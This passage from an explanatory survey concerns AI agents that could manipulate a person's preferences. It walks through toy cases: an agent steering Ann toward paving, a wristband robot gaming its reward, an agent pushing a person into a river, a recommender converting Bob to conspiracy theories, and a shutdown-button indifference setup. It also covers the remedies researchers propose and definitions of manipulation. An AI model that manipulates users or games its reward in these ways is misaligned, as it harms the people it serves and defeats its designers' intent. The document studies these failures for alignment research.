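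Causal reasoning would also help the agent whose copy could take over an imagined ideal society. A causal reasoner treats the society's verdict as fixed, because nothing it does in the real world causes that verdict, while an evidential reasoner counts the copy's takeover as good news. Demski found it interesting that causal decision theory seems to recommend ignoring one's influence on the target, which looks like the right policy here.

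Demski suspected a deep connection between the two, which he explained through the philosophical idea of direction of fit. If an agent's beliefs don't match the world, it should change its beliefs, but if the world doesn't match its goals, it should change the world. The agent has beliefs about what Ann wants, so it should adjust those beliefs to fit her. Demski warned that this picture was too tidy and probably wrong in some respect.

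The case of Ann herself is different because pictures of muddy lawns do cause her to want paving. An agent with the final-wishes goal would therefore steer her if it followed causal decision theory. To leave her alone, it would have to ignore its actual influence on what she wants.

### A robot that hands out wristbands

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) collects several ways to make an agent ignore an effect, and illustrates them with a robot at a concert. Half the people who arrive are old enough to drink, and each person has a two-in-three chance of looking old enough if they are, or too young if they aren't. The robot can give someone a wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID and lose 1 point. If it doesn't ask, there is a 1 per cent chance that a human will check, correct any mistake and deduct 1 point from the robot. Later the robot works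 at the bar, where it earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to anyone else.

The robot averages about 0.50 points per person if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to everyone. The wristbands were supposed to show whom the robot should serve, but it uses them to create customers it is allowed to serve, much as the final-wishes agent makes Ann want paving.

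One remedy is for the robot to serve people according to whether they would have had a wristband if it had always asked for ID. This is the approach of the counterfactual reward function, with "always ask" as the safe policy. Another remedy is effective disbelief, in which the robot behaves as if a human will check every customer. Giving a teenager a wristband would then always lead to a fine and never to a drink, so the robot gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults.

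Armstrong and O'Rourke also extend the compensating reward to any change of goal. This would help with the agent that keeps Ann away from her neighbour's patio in case she comes home wanting paving. If her garden is worth 6 by her present wishes and paving would be worth 10 by her new ones, the agent receives 6 − 10 = −4 when she changes her mind. Added to the 10 from paving, this gives the same total of 6 it expects if her wishes stay the same, so it has no reason to keep her at home or send her next door. The compensating reward is fragile, though, because the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it.

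### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed the most general version of the proposal in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They divide the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately, as a person's political beliefs might be. In Ann's case, Z is what she wants and S is everything else, including the yard.

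In their causal influence diagram, the agent's action at each step affects both parts of the next state. The two parts also affect each other from one step to the next, and both affect the reward. The agent can therefore use Ann's wishes to gain reward in several ways:

- action → what Ann wants → reward
- action → yard → what Ann wants → reward
- action → what Ann wants → yard → reward

The last path matters if, for instance, Ann cancels work she doesn't want. Farquhar and colleagues block all three paths by deleting the arrows into Z from the agent's actions and from S. Z can still change over time and affect everything else, but no path leads to it from the agent's actions. An agent that plans with this diagram therefore can't have an instrumental goal of influencing Z.

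The objective compares the action the agent is considering, a, with a default action, ā. Let π be the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. Apart from a constant, the score of a is

U(a, π, Z_ā),

the total reward that would follow from a and π if the delicate part developed as it would have done after ā. To calculate this, the agent first predicts how Z would develop after the default action. It then predicts what a would do to the rest of the world, with those values of Z put in place of the real ones.

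According to Farquhar and colleagues, the most principled way to get these values is to predict what would happen under a default policy that the designers trust. When that is too hard, designers can use a rule for how the delicate part tends to change, or hold it at its present value. Some earlier designs are special cases of this approach. An agent that judges its plans by its present reward function holds the function's settings fixed, and one with a counterfactual reward function uses a default policy.

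The researchers tested the objective on a toy problem in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10. An agent that holds the person's position fixed in its model predicts that pushing won't clear the path, so it takes the long route. When the researchers made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short route. They consider this useful flexibility because the agent adapts to what has happened. Similarly, an agent that steered Ann by accident would then lay the paving.

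Their other experiment simulated a service that recommended articles to ten types of user and earned a point for each click. Users who clicked came back more often, and users became more interested in the topics they were shown. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust. Users' preferences drifted more slowly under the path-specific objective than under ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy and no noticeable effect on loyalty.

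Preferences still drifted, even though the service had no incentive to change them. Random recommendations moved them somewhat, and accurate ones moved them more because they kept showing people the same topics. A path-specific objective is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. An example can show that something is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that it is stable.

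In practice, designers also have to draw the causal diagram and observe at least part of the delicate state, which is hard when that state consists of beliefs or wishes. Beyond a single time step, they can't measure path-specific effects by experiment alone, but they can calculate them in a simulation or estimate them with further assumptions.

### When the prior decides

Demski's objection about priors concerns the gap Armstrong had noticed. If the agent ignores its influence on Ann, it still needs probabilities for what she will want, and these may depend more on the agent than on her.

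In his extreme case, people adopt whatever values the agent suggests. If Ann is like this, the probability that she will want paving is the probability that the agent will suggest it. Suppose the agent's prior for suggesting paving is 0.7. If it holds that number fixed, paving is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and a garden is worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, so the agent lays paving. If the prior is 0.3, paving is worth 3 and a garden 4.2, so it plants a garden. Ann is the same in both cases, so the different choices come only from the agent's prior.

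The agent could use its actual policy instead of an arbitrary prior, as it does in Taylor's formula. A policy is acceptable under this formula if no other policy would score higher with the button behaving as it does under the first policy. In Taylor's example, an agent is rewarded for making paperclips if nobody presses its shutdown button and for shutting down if somebody does. The humans press the button if the agent makes ten paperclips, but not if it shuts down at once. The agent can also press the button itself or destroy it, but both options are worse.

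If p is the chance of a press, shutting down immediately is worth 10p and making paperclips is worth 10(1 − p). An agent that always took one of these actions would see that it should have taken the other. Taylor found that the only acceptable policy is to choose between the two at random, in this case with equal probability.

This gets rid of the prior, but it doesn't help if Ann adopts every suggestion. If the agent always suggests a garden, she will want one, and planting it is the best response. The same is true of paving. Both policies pass the test, so the result still depends on something other than Ann.

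The approach has another drawback, which a commenter on Taylor's post illustrated with a coin that determines whether someone will press the button. The agent sees the coin before it acts but ignores it, because it uses a fixed probability for the button press. A similar agent might see Ann reading gardening magazines, which it did nothing to encourage, and ignore what this suggests about her values. Another reader thought the agent was right to ignore the coin, because the coin matters only through its effect on the button.

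A trusted default policy is a better reply to Demski's case, as long as Ann would want something if the agent made no suggestion. The agent can then use that wish, which is a fact about her. If she would want nothing, any method has to base its answer on something else.

The prior also matters less when people are less suggestible. Suppose Ann adopts the agent's suggestion half the time and otherwise follows her own wish, which is equally likely to be for paving or a garden. A prior of 0.7 then gives paving a probability of 0.6, and a prior of 0.3 gives it 0.4. Paving beats a garden by 6 to 2.4 in the first case and by 4 to 3.6 in the second, so the agent lays paving either way.

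### Sally and Ben

Demski also objected that the edited model can become very strange. He imagines an agent that must not manipulate Sally, its creator. Ben is in the same room, hears everything the agent says, and is just as easily influenced. In the edited model, the agent's words change Ben's mind but not Sally's, so the agent may plan for them to react differently when they will react the same way.

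For example, Sally and Ben might both want the last ticket to a concert. The agent criticizes the concert, expecting Ben to lose interest and Sally to get the ticket. Instead, both lose interest and nobody uses the ticket. The agent had no motive to change what Sally wanted but did so anyway, and the plan failed even by her original wishes.

A similar problem can arise with one person. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes a game company whose AI chooses opponents for new players. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon tends to overrate that weapon and buy it. To remove the AI's incentive to exploit this, designers have it predict what players would buy if their opinion of the weapons hadn't changed. That works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy one that is no better. But if the flashy weapon is a mace, a player who loses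 to it also learns something about how to fight with one.

The AI now has to predict what a player would buy after learning about maces without overrating them. In its data, players who learn about maces also overrate them, so it can't tell whether they buy maces because they overrate them or because they have learned to use them. If it decides they buy maces because they have learned to use them, holding their opinions fixed changes nothing, and it goes on matching players against opponents with maces. It might also find a few unusual players who learned about maces without overrating them, such as an artist who bought one for its looks, and base its treatment of everyone on them.

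One reply is that the agent doesn't have to believe the edited model. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent that acts as if an event were impossible behaves exactly like an agent that has true beliefs and receives a constant reward whenever the event happens. If I get the same amount on heads however I bet, I will bet as though the coin could only land tails. Similarly, the wristband robot can know that humans check only one customer in a hundred, provided it cares only about the customers they check.

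But this result requires an event whose probability the agent can't affect. If there were a 1 per cent chance that Ann was immune to steering, the agent could care only about that possibility, in which asking is worth 8 and steering 4. It would then ask her, and all its beliefs would be true. The very hard problem assumes that manipulation is always possible, so there may be no such possibility to care about. And even with true beliefs, an agent that cared only about worlds in which Sally was immune would still run the concert down.

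Another reply is that the agent is supposed to plan with a model that differs from reality. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post, who had designed similar agents, gives the example of a site that shows a reader a chain of five links. The reader follows each link about cats with probability 0.5. They follow the first link about pandas with probability 0.4, but the post it leads to makes them so fond of pandas that they follow every later panda link. Five panda links therefore yield 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, against about 0.97 for cats. An agent that ignores the change in the reader's opinion wrongly expects only about 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it chooses cats and doesn't exploit the reader.

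A natural compromise would be to predict the world accurately and hold the person's wishes fixed only when scoring the result. The counterfactual reward function works like this. Everitt and colleagues showed that it removes the incentive to tamper, assuming that a reward function's settings don't directly affect the world, but people's wishes do. Suppose the agent serves Ann's earlier wish for paving, and she will cancel the work unless it steers her back to wanting it. With accurate predictions, steering her saves the paving and scores 9. In the fully edited model, the prediction is that she cancels whatever the agent does. This is false, but it protects Ann because steering her then scores −1. The same kind of false prediction causes the trouble with Sally and Ben.

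### Which pathways to delete

Demski didn't know how anyone would identify the manipulative pathways. If designers delete too few, the agent can use the ones that remain. Suppose they remove the effect of the muddy-lawn pictures, but the agent can also change Ann's mind by getting her neighbour to talk to her, with a penalty of 1.5. That plan is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, which is more than asking is worth. Soares and colleagues raise the same difficulty about penalties for deception. They think such penalties would lead an agent to look for exotic ways of influencing people that don't meet the definition of deception.

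Deleting every pathway to Ann's wishes avoids this, but it also removes influence she might welcome. For example, the agent could draw honest sketches of both yards to help her decide, and she might discover that she had never really wanted paving. In the edited model, nothing the agent shows Ann affects her wishes, so it has no reason to draw the sketches to help her decide.

Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision. Designers can't make it from their diagrams alone, because honest sketches and pictures of muddy lawns would both appear as an arrow from the agent's action to what Ann wants.

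## Which kinds of influence count as manipulation?

To keep the honest sketches and block the muddy-lawn pictures, an agent needs a standard that its causal diagram doesn't contain. Some researchers would avoid the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) object in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that almost any AI system in contact with people influences them, and that some systems are useful only because they do. For example, a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises has to change what the student believes, and the student may have asked for that.

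Two cases help to compare the alternatives. In both, Ann wants a garden, and the agent would score more if she wanted paving.

- **The timed fact.** A garden needs weeding every week. The agent waits to mention this until Ann comes home exhausted, because that is when she is most likely to give up on the garden.
- **The argument.** The agent points out that Ann spends every summer abroad, so a garden would dry out. She thinks it over, agrees, and decides on paving.

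In both cases, everything the agent tells her is true, and she ends up wanting the same thing. Most people would probably object only to the case where the agent timed when it told her a fact.

### What philosophers have proposed

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes accounts of it as bypassing reason, as trickery, as pressure, and as indifference to a person's reasons. These accounts would probably classify Ann's two cases as follows.

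| Manipulation is influence that | Timed fact | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| bypasses conscious reasoning | yes, if a hidden motive is enough | no |
| tricks someone into a faulty state of mind | yes, if she dwells on weeding too much | no, if the argument is sound |
| puts pressure on someone | no | no |
| ignores whether it shows someone good reasons | yes | depends on why the agent chose it |

Taken literally, bypassing reason is a very demanding standard. A subliminal advertisement would meet it if such advertisements worked as people imagine, but Ann's case doesn't, because she thinks about the weeding before she gives up on the garden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended a weaker version in 2019, which defines manipulation as hidden influence. Ann's case fits this definition because she doesn't know why she is hearing the fact tonight. But some manipulation hides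 nothing. A teenager who nags for a new phone is open about wanting one. An agent could also admit to Ann that it had waited until she was tired, and the fact might still put her off gardening.

A broader version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation. That includes too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing up for an interview.

Trickery accounts extend the idea of deception. In 1996, Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. For example, a manipulator might try to give someone a false belief or draw their attention to something less relevant to the choice. The timed fact gives Ann no false belief, but it may make weeding weigh more in her decision than it should. How much it should weigh depends on how much she minds weeding and would enjoy the garden, which the agent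 is trying to learn. Other philosophers define manipulation as interference with a person's response to reasons, and they also have to specify which reasons count.

Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whose standard determines whether the state of mind a manipulator induces is faulty. Some require it to be faulty in fact, while others require only that the manipulator think it is. The second standard would be a poor safeguard against an agent with mistaken opinions. If the agent sincerely believed that weeding was the most important fact about gardens, it could mention weeding every night, and this would not count as manipulation under that standard.

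Pressure means attaching a bad consequence to refusal, without going as far as coercion. For example, a doctor may let a patient see that he will be upset if she doesn't take a drug. The agent does nothing like this to Ann in either case. Most philosophers who discuss pressure regard it as only one form of manipulation. In 2025, Noggle tried to unite pressure and trickery by treating both as ways of inducing mistakes. Under pressure, the mistake is to act against one's own better judgement, so an agent that used this account would need to know what Ann's better judgement was.

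Michael Klenk proposed the account based on indifference, in which a manipulator disregards whether a method of influence reveals reasons to the person. The agent in the timed case chose its moment because Ann was tired, so it manipulated her. Its argument would also have been manipulative, even though it was sound, if the agent had picked it from a thousand messages because it was the most likely to change her mind. The same argument would not be manipulative if the agent had chosen it to show her something relevant.

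Klenk's account fits the very hard problem better than the others because it makes whether influence is manipulative depend on how the agent makes decisions. The final-wishes agent is indifferent in his sense whenever it scores messages only by their results. The account also applies to software without humanlike intentions, such as an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps whichever sells most. But designers would still have to build an agent that isn't indifferent. Such an agent would have to care about showing Ann good reasons, so it would need a standard for what counts as a good reason for her.

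There may be no exact line between manipulation and other kinds of influence. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that influence is more or less manipulative depending on features such as secrecy and the use of psychological weaknesses, none of which is essential. Cass Sunstein, who has proposed a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose. An approximate definition is less reassuring in an agent's objective, because it would be one more proxy for the agent to exploit.

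### Definitions written for artificial agents

Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The agent has the same incentive to change Ann's wishes whether it uses the timed fact or the argument. A causal influence diagram shows this incentive as the path from action to wishes to reward. An incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because the agent may never act on it. It isn't strictly necessary either, because there is a tiny chance that a system with random settings would behave very manipulatively.

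Intent separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Under Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent roughly intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to score higher. Henry Ashton's definition also covers results. An agent intends a result if it had alternatives, foresaw that its action would cause the result, could observe the result, and benefited from it. If each message was the best plan available, the agent intended to change Ann's mind both times.

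Tests of intent could still show why the agent sends its messages when it does. If evening messages stopped putting Ann off gardening and the agent switched to mornings, when messages still had that effect, that would be good evidence that it had been choosing the times for their effect on her.

Deception is easier to define. Researchers broadly agree that a deceiver intends to cause a belief that it thinks is false, and this definition doesn't depend on what Ann would endorse. Designers need to know only what the agent believes and what it is trying to make her believe, although both can be hard to find out when the agent is a language model. A ban on deception would stop an agent from faking pictures of muddy lawns, but not from showing Ann photographs of real lawns in February. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about recent crashes to keep you off a plane.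 That may still be deceptive if the speaker wants you to overestimate the danger, but Ann could be put off gardens without believing anything false about them.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They regard an influence that people know about as persuasion if those people meaningfully assent to it, and as coercion if they don't. But the agent may be able to obtain that assent by further influence. It is also unclear how much Ann would have to know for an influence not to be covert. She might not know how the agent makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is there. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

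Harm depends even more directly on values. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss compares how well off a person is after an action with how well off she would have been without it. Suppose Ann wanted a garden, and the agent steered her into wanting paving and then laid it. By her earlier wishes, the paving is worth −1 and the garden would have been worth 6, so the agent harmed her. By her later wishes, the paving is worth 9 and the garden would have been worth 0, so the agent helped her. Both judgments compare the same two outcomes but use different values.

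Definitions from the past two years rely on similar elements. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Ann knows the final-wishes agent's aim, so it might claim that it isn't manipulating her by this definition, but she doesn't know that it has found an easier way to satisfy her.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) considers whose interests an influence serves. An agent that prompts someone to stand up may be helping them if their vital signs suggest a health risk, but may be exploiting them if it does so mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules. The final-wishes agent has no insurer or other client, and it steers Ann in order to satisfy her. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that definitions also vary between fields. In one legal sense, manipulation can mean inducing people to do something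 they did not originally intend, which would include the argument about Ann's summers.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. The paper distinguishes process harm, which manipulation always causes, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the result is bad for the person. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when significant harm results or is likely.

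Akbulut and colleagues assess process harm by counting manipulative cues in a model's messages, and outcome harm by measuring changes in what people believe and do. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest persuasion may have caused some of the change. This measure therefore wouldn't distinguish the timed fact from the argument if both changed Ann's mind. Counting cues would distinguish them only if bad timing were listed as a cue.

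The company's safety rules use a different definition. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for models with dangerous manipulative abilities, which the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The threshold may help decide when a model needs safeguards against misuse. It wouldn't help an agent choose what to tell Ann, because it takes the meaning of "manipulative" for granted and otherwise concerns the size of the effect and the harm.

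### Crossing a boundary

A definition that did not refer to a person's values would avoid much of this difficulty. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, offered a possible basis for one in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He wanted to define the boundary of a living system in terms of information and causation, which different parties could agree on more easily than preferences.

Critch's definition uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives us no more information about the inside. At each time t, he divides the world into the environment Eₜ, the system's interior Vₜ, and a boundary. The passive part of the boundary, Pₜ, carries influence inwards, and the active part, Aₜ, carries it outwards. For Ann, Eₜ includes the agent and the yard, Pₜ is what her senses take in, Vₜ is the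 state of her brain, and Aₜ is what she says and does.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a boundary violation as infiltration, or influence that gets inside without passing through the boundary. Infiltration at time t can be written as

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ),

which is the information that the environment gives about Ann's next thoughts and actions when we already know her present state and what she perceives. These quantities are then combined over time. If the agent secretly stimulated Ann's brain through an electrode, the electrode's settings would help us predict her next thought even if we knew everything she had seen and heard. The result would be greater than zero.

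This criterion doesn't depend on what Ann would endorse, but it also doesn't rule out the pictures of muddy lawns. Once we know what she has seen, knowing the agent's plans as well doesn't help us predict what she will think next. The same is true of the timed fact and the argument. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* objected that closing hidden channels doesn't help much if an attacker can still take over through the ordinary ones.

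Critch also describes a system by its decision rule, which determines how it responds to what it perceives. In his example, two single-celled paramecia open their membranes to exchange DNA. This crosses their boundaries without violating them, as long as each cell opens its membrane according to its own decision rule. Critch judges a decision rule by how well it predicts what the system does, not by how good the decisions are. So if pictures of muddy lawns reliably turn Ann against gardens, that reaction is part of her rule, and the pictures don't violate it.

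Critch requires the system to keep making decisions, so destroying Ann's ability to decide would be a violation. But changing her preference from a garden to paving would leave that ability intact. To protect her from the pictures, we would have to replace her actual rule with the one she would want to follow, which depends on what she endorses.

It is also unclear which boundary the agent should respect. *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* explains that the same thing can lie inside many nested Markov blankets. Suppose Ann keeps her plans for the yard in a notebook, and the agent secretly edits it. The edit is infiltration if the boundary encloses both Ann and her notebook, but if the boundary is her skin, the agent has changed only what she will read later.

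*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* summarises a different objection. If the variables are the physical properties of small regions of space and time, a blanket can't easily follow something that moves, such as a jumping grasshopper. One reader replied that a blanket can be defined by statistical independence, without tying it to a fixed set of regions, and Demski later withdrew the criticism.

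### What the person would endorse

Since many of these accounts end up relying on Ann's own standards, we could define manipulation directly as influence she would not endorse if she understood it. She would probably resent the agent for waiting until she was tired, but be glad that it reminded her about her summers.

This doesn't quite match the ordinary meaning of "manipulation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Tonya might well endorse what he did, but it would still have been better if he had found a way to help her without manipulation. Conversely, it is intrusive to keep giving rational arguments to a person who has made it clear that they don't want them, but it isn't manipulation. Designers might accept such mismatches if they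 only wanted an agent that avoids influencing people in ways those people object to.

A more serious problem is that the agent can also influence what Ann endorses. Suppose it may steer her only if she approves afterwards. It could steer her towards paving, for a penalty of 1, and then convince her that she was lucky to be steered, for a further penalty of 0.5. That plan scores 10 − 1 − 0.5 = 8.5, still more than the 8 it expects from asking her.

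If designers count her approval only when the agent didn't manipulate her into giving it, their definition of manipulation is circular. They could instead ask whether she approves of how the agent won her approval, but the agent could influence that answer too.

To escape this circle, designers need a form of endorsement that the agent can't affect. They could use what Ann endorsed beforehand, what she would endorse if the agent had stayed off, or what she would endorse at her best. Designers might also have chosen any of these versions of Ann as the target, and each version has the same faults in either role. For example, an agent that predicts what a better-informed Ann would endorse has to decide what to imagine telling her and in what order, and those choices may affect the answer.

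Endorsing methods of influence in advance works better than endorsing wishes in advance, because it leaves Ann free to change her mind. If in spring she approves methods such as honest sketches and sound arguments, those methods can change her wishes as often as she likes. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar idea for social media. Facebook could ask people how much time they would want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues warn that this would not entirely avoid value judgements, because platforms have conflicts of interest with their users and some preferences may be unethical to respect.

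A list of approved methods would also have gaps. Ann can't judge a technique that nobody has thought of yet. And even if she approves of the agent telling her true and relevant facts about gardens, it can still influence her by choosing which evening to tell her about the weeding.

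## Can any objective for changeable values avoid both manipulation and inaction?

Designers could leave "manipulation" undefined and tell the agent only which values to score outcomes by, such as Ann's present values, her later values or some mixture. That choice would also determine which kinds of influence the agent is rewarded for. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of making it and found that each one either rewards influence people may not want or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the agent's best option. Their paper is probably the strongest formal evidence against a perfect solution to the very hard problem, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

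### Values that change during the task

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function. The dynamic-reward version (DR-MDP) that Carroll and colleagues define has a family of reward functions instead, one for each state of mind θ the person might be in. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the transition rule becomes

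T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind, given the present ones and the agent's action.

θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning a reward function can't reliably separate them. To such a method, a person who clicks on misleading headlines looks like a person who prefers them.

Each θ can also score steps that the person goes through in a different state of mind. For example, Ann can have a view today about what the agent should do once it has steered her. Let R(θ, t) be the score that θ gives to step t. If the task lasts H steps, a policy is optimal with respect to θ when it maximises the expected value of

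Σ R(θ, t), summed over t = 0, …, H − 1.

Sometimes one policy is optimal under every θ the person could reach, and the agent can follow it. When no such policy exists, the problem is normatively ambiguous.

One objection is that Ann's state of mind could be treated as part of the state of the world, with a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent any rule for scoring whole histories if its states record everything that has happened so far, but someone still has to choose the rule.

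### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, an AI system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state of mind. Natural Bob gives 10 to a step where the system does nothing and −100 to a step where it shows him the theories, even if he already believes them by then. Converted Bob gives −100 to a step where it does nothing and 100 to a step where it shows him the theories. The table shows the totals over three steps when Bob starts out natural.

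| Plan | By natural Bob's values | By converted Bob's values | By the values he has at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show them | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always show them | −300 | 300 | 100 |

No plan is best by both sets of values, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

The last column shows real-time reward, which scores each step by the values Bob has at that step. The first showing scores −100 because he hasn't changed yet, and the next two score 100 each. Over two steps, always showing him the theories scores 0 and never showing them scores 20, so the system doesn't show them. Over three or more steps, it converts him. Over ten steps, always showing them scores 800 and never showing them scores 100.

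Accepting this result because converted Bob gets what he wants requires adding up scores over time and comparing natural Bob's points with converted Bob's. Philosophers and economists dispute both practices. Natural Bob could try to prevent his conversion by objecting more strongly. He would have to score the first showing below −170 if there are three steps, and below −800 if there are ten. But converted Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and the contest has no natural stopping point.

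Maximizing real-time reward can lead an agent to influence a person even when both the person's original and altered values favor doing nothing. In another example, the original values give 5 to a step on which the agent does nothing and 0 to a step on which it influences the person, while the altered values give 25 and 20. If the agent influences the person twice and then stops, it collects 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 in real-time reward, against 15 for doing nothing throughout. Riggable learners also choose options that are worse by every set of values under consideration.

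### Serving the values Bob started with

Designers could instead have the system score every step by Bob's initial values. If he starts out natural, the system leaves him alone. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he stops believing them, it converts him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob about his values again from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask it to continue.

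Lock-in can do harm even when nobody has manipulated the person beforehand. For example, a therapy chatbot might learn what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may then encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot.

Maximizing initial reward can also change a person's values in the opposite direction. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a case adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it. By his initial values, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then score each step at −10. We can construct similar examples in which the later dissatisfaction is as great as we like.

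The assistant isn't trying to change what Derek wants, so the change would count as a side effect in a causal influence diagram. Carroll and colleagues count it as influence anyway. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it makes values develop differently over time than they would if the agent did nothing. This definition covers more than the changes the agent has a motive to cause, but it is closer to what Derek would care about.

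It is less clear whether the assistant does wrong. Derek's ambition already allowed for unhappiness, so some people would want the assistant to help him. Carroll and colleagues judged its behaviour undesirable, but warned that readers might disagree with such judgements.

### The eight objectives

In the table, θₜ is the person's state of mind at step t, and P₀(θₜ = θ) is the probability that it would be θ if the agent did nothing. Sums without a stated range run over all steps.

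| Objective | What the agent looks for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | highest Σ R(θₜ, t) | converts Bob |
| Final reward | highest Σ R(θ_H, t) | converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| Initial reward | highest Σ R(θ₀, t) | locks in a converted Bob; makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | highest Σ P₀(θₜ = θ) × R(θ, t), summed over all t and θ | makes Derek a poet |
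| Constrained real-time reward | highest Σ R(θₜ, t) among policies that leave the pattern of values as it would have been | often has to do nothing |
| Myopic reward | highest R(θₜ, t) for the present step only | keeps a converted Bob converted; makes Derek a poet |
| Privileged reward | highest Σ R(θ*, t) for one chosen θ* | needs someone to choose θ*; can make Derek a poet |
| ParetoUD | an efficient policy that no θ rates below doing nothing | often has to do nothing |

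Final reward has some appeal, because people often understand their situation better in hindsight. But it ignores every earlier objection, so the system only has to show Bob the conspiracy theories once to convert him. At the end, converted Bob gives that step 100, whereas natural Bob would have given 10 to a step without the theories. The final-wishes agent in Ann's yard had the same goal and fault. If Alice asks such an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, it may score higher by soothing her worries about her health and ordering the fast food.

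Derek's assistant behaves more strangely under this objective. Its best plan is to push him to write until the last step and then stop, presumably so that he is ambitious again when he looks back.

Natural shifts reward uses the values the person would have had if the agent had stayed off. Privileged reward includes proposals to serve someone's idealised values. Designers then have to specify who the idealised person is, and the agent may still move the real person away from that ideal. If they choose Derek's ambitious self as the ideal, for example, his assistant moves him away from it.

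Constrained real-time reward forbids any policy that would alter how the person's values develop. This also prevents the agent from helping people improve their values, as a good teacher or therapist might. In most of the examples, the only optimal policy under this objective was to do nothing.

### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to permit some influence without having to say which kinds are legitimate. Let EU(θ, π) be the total score that θ expects from policy π. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if

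EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach.

The agent picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better according to one θ and at least as good according to all the others. The rule never adds one self's points to another's, so it avoids the comparison that caused trouble for real-time reward.

In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can do nothing, or it can encourage one of the careers, which Taylor will then prefer. The present Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think staying stuck is the worst result, so the system may encourage either one.

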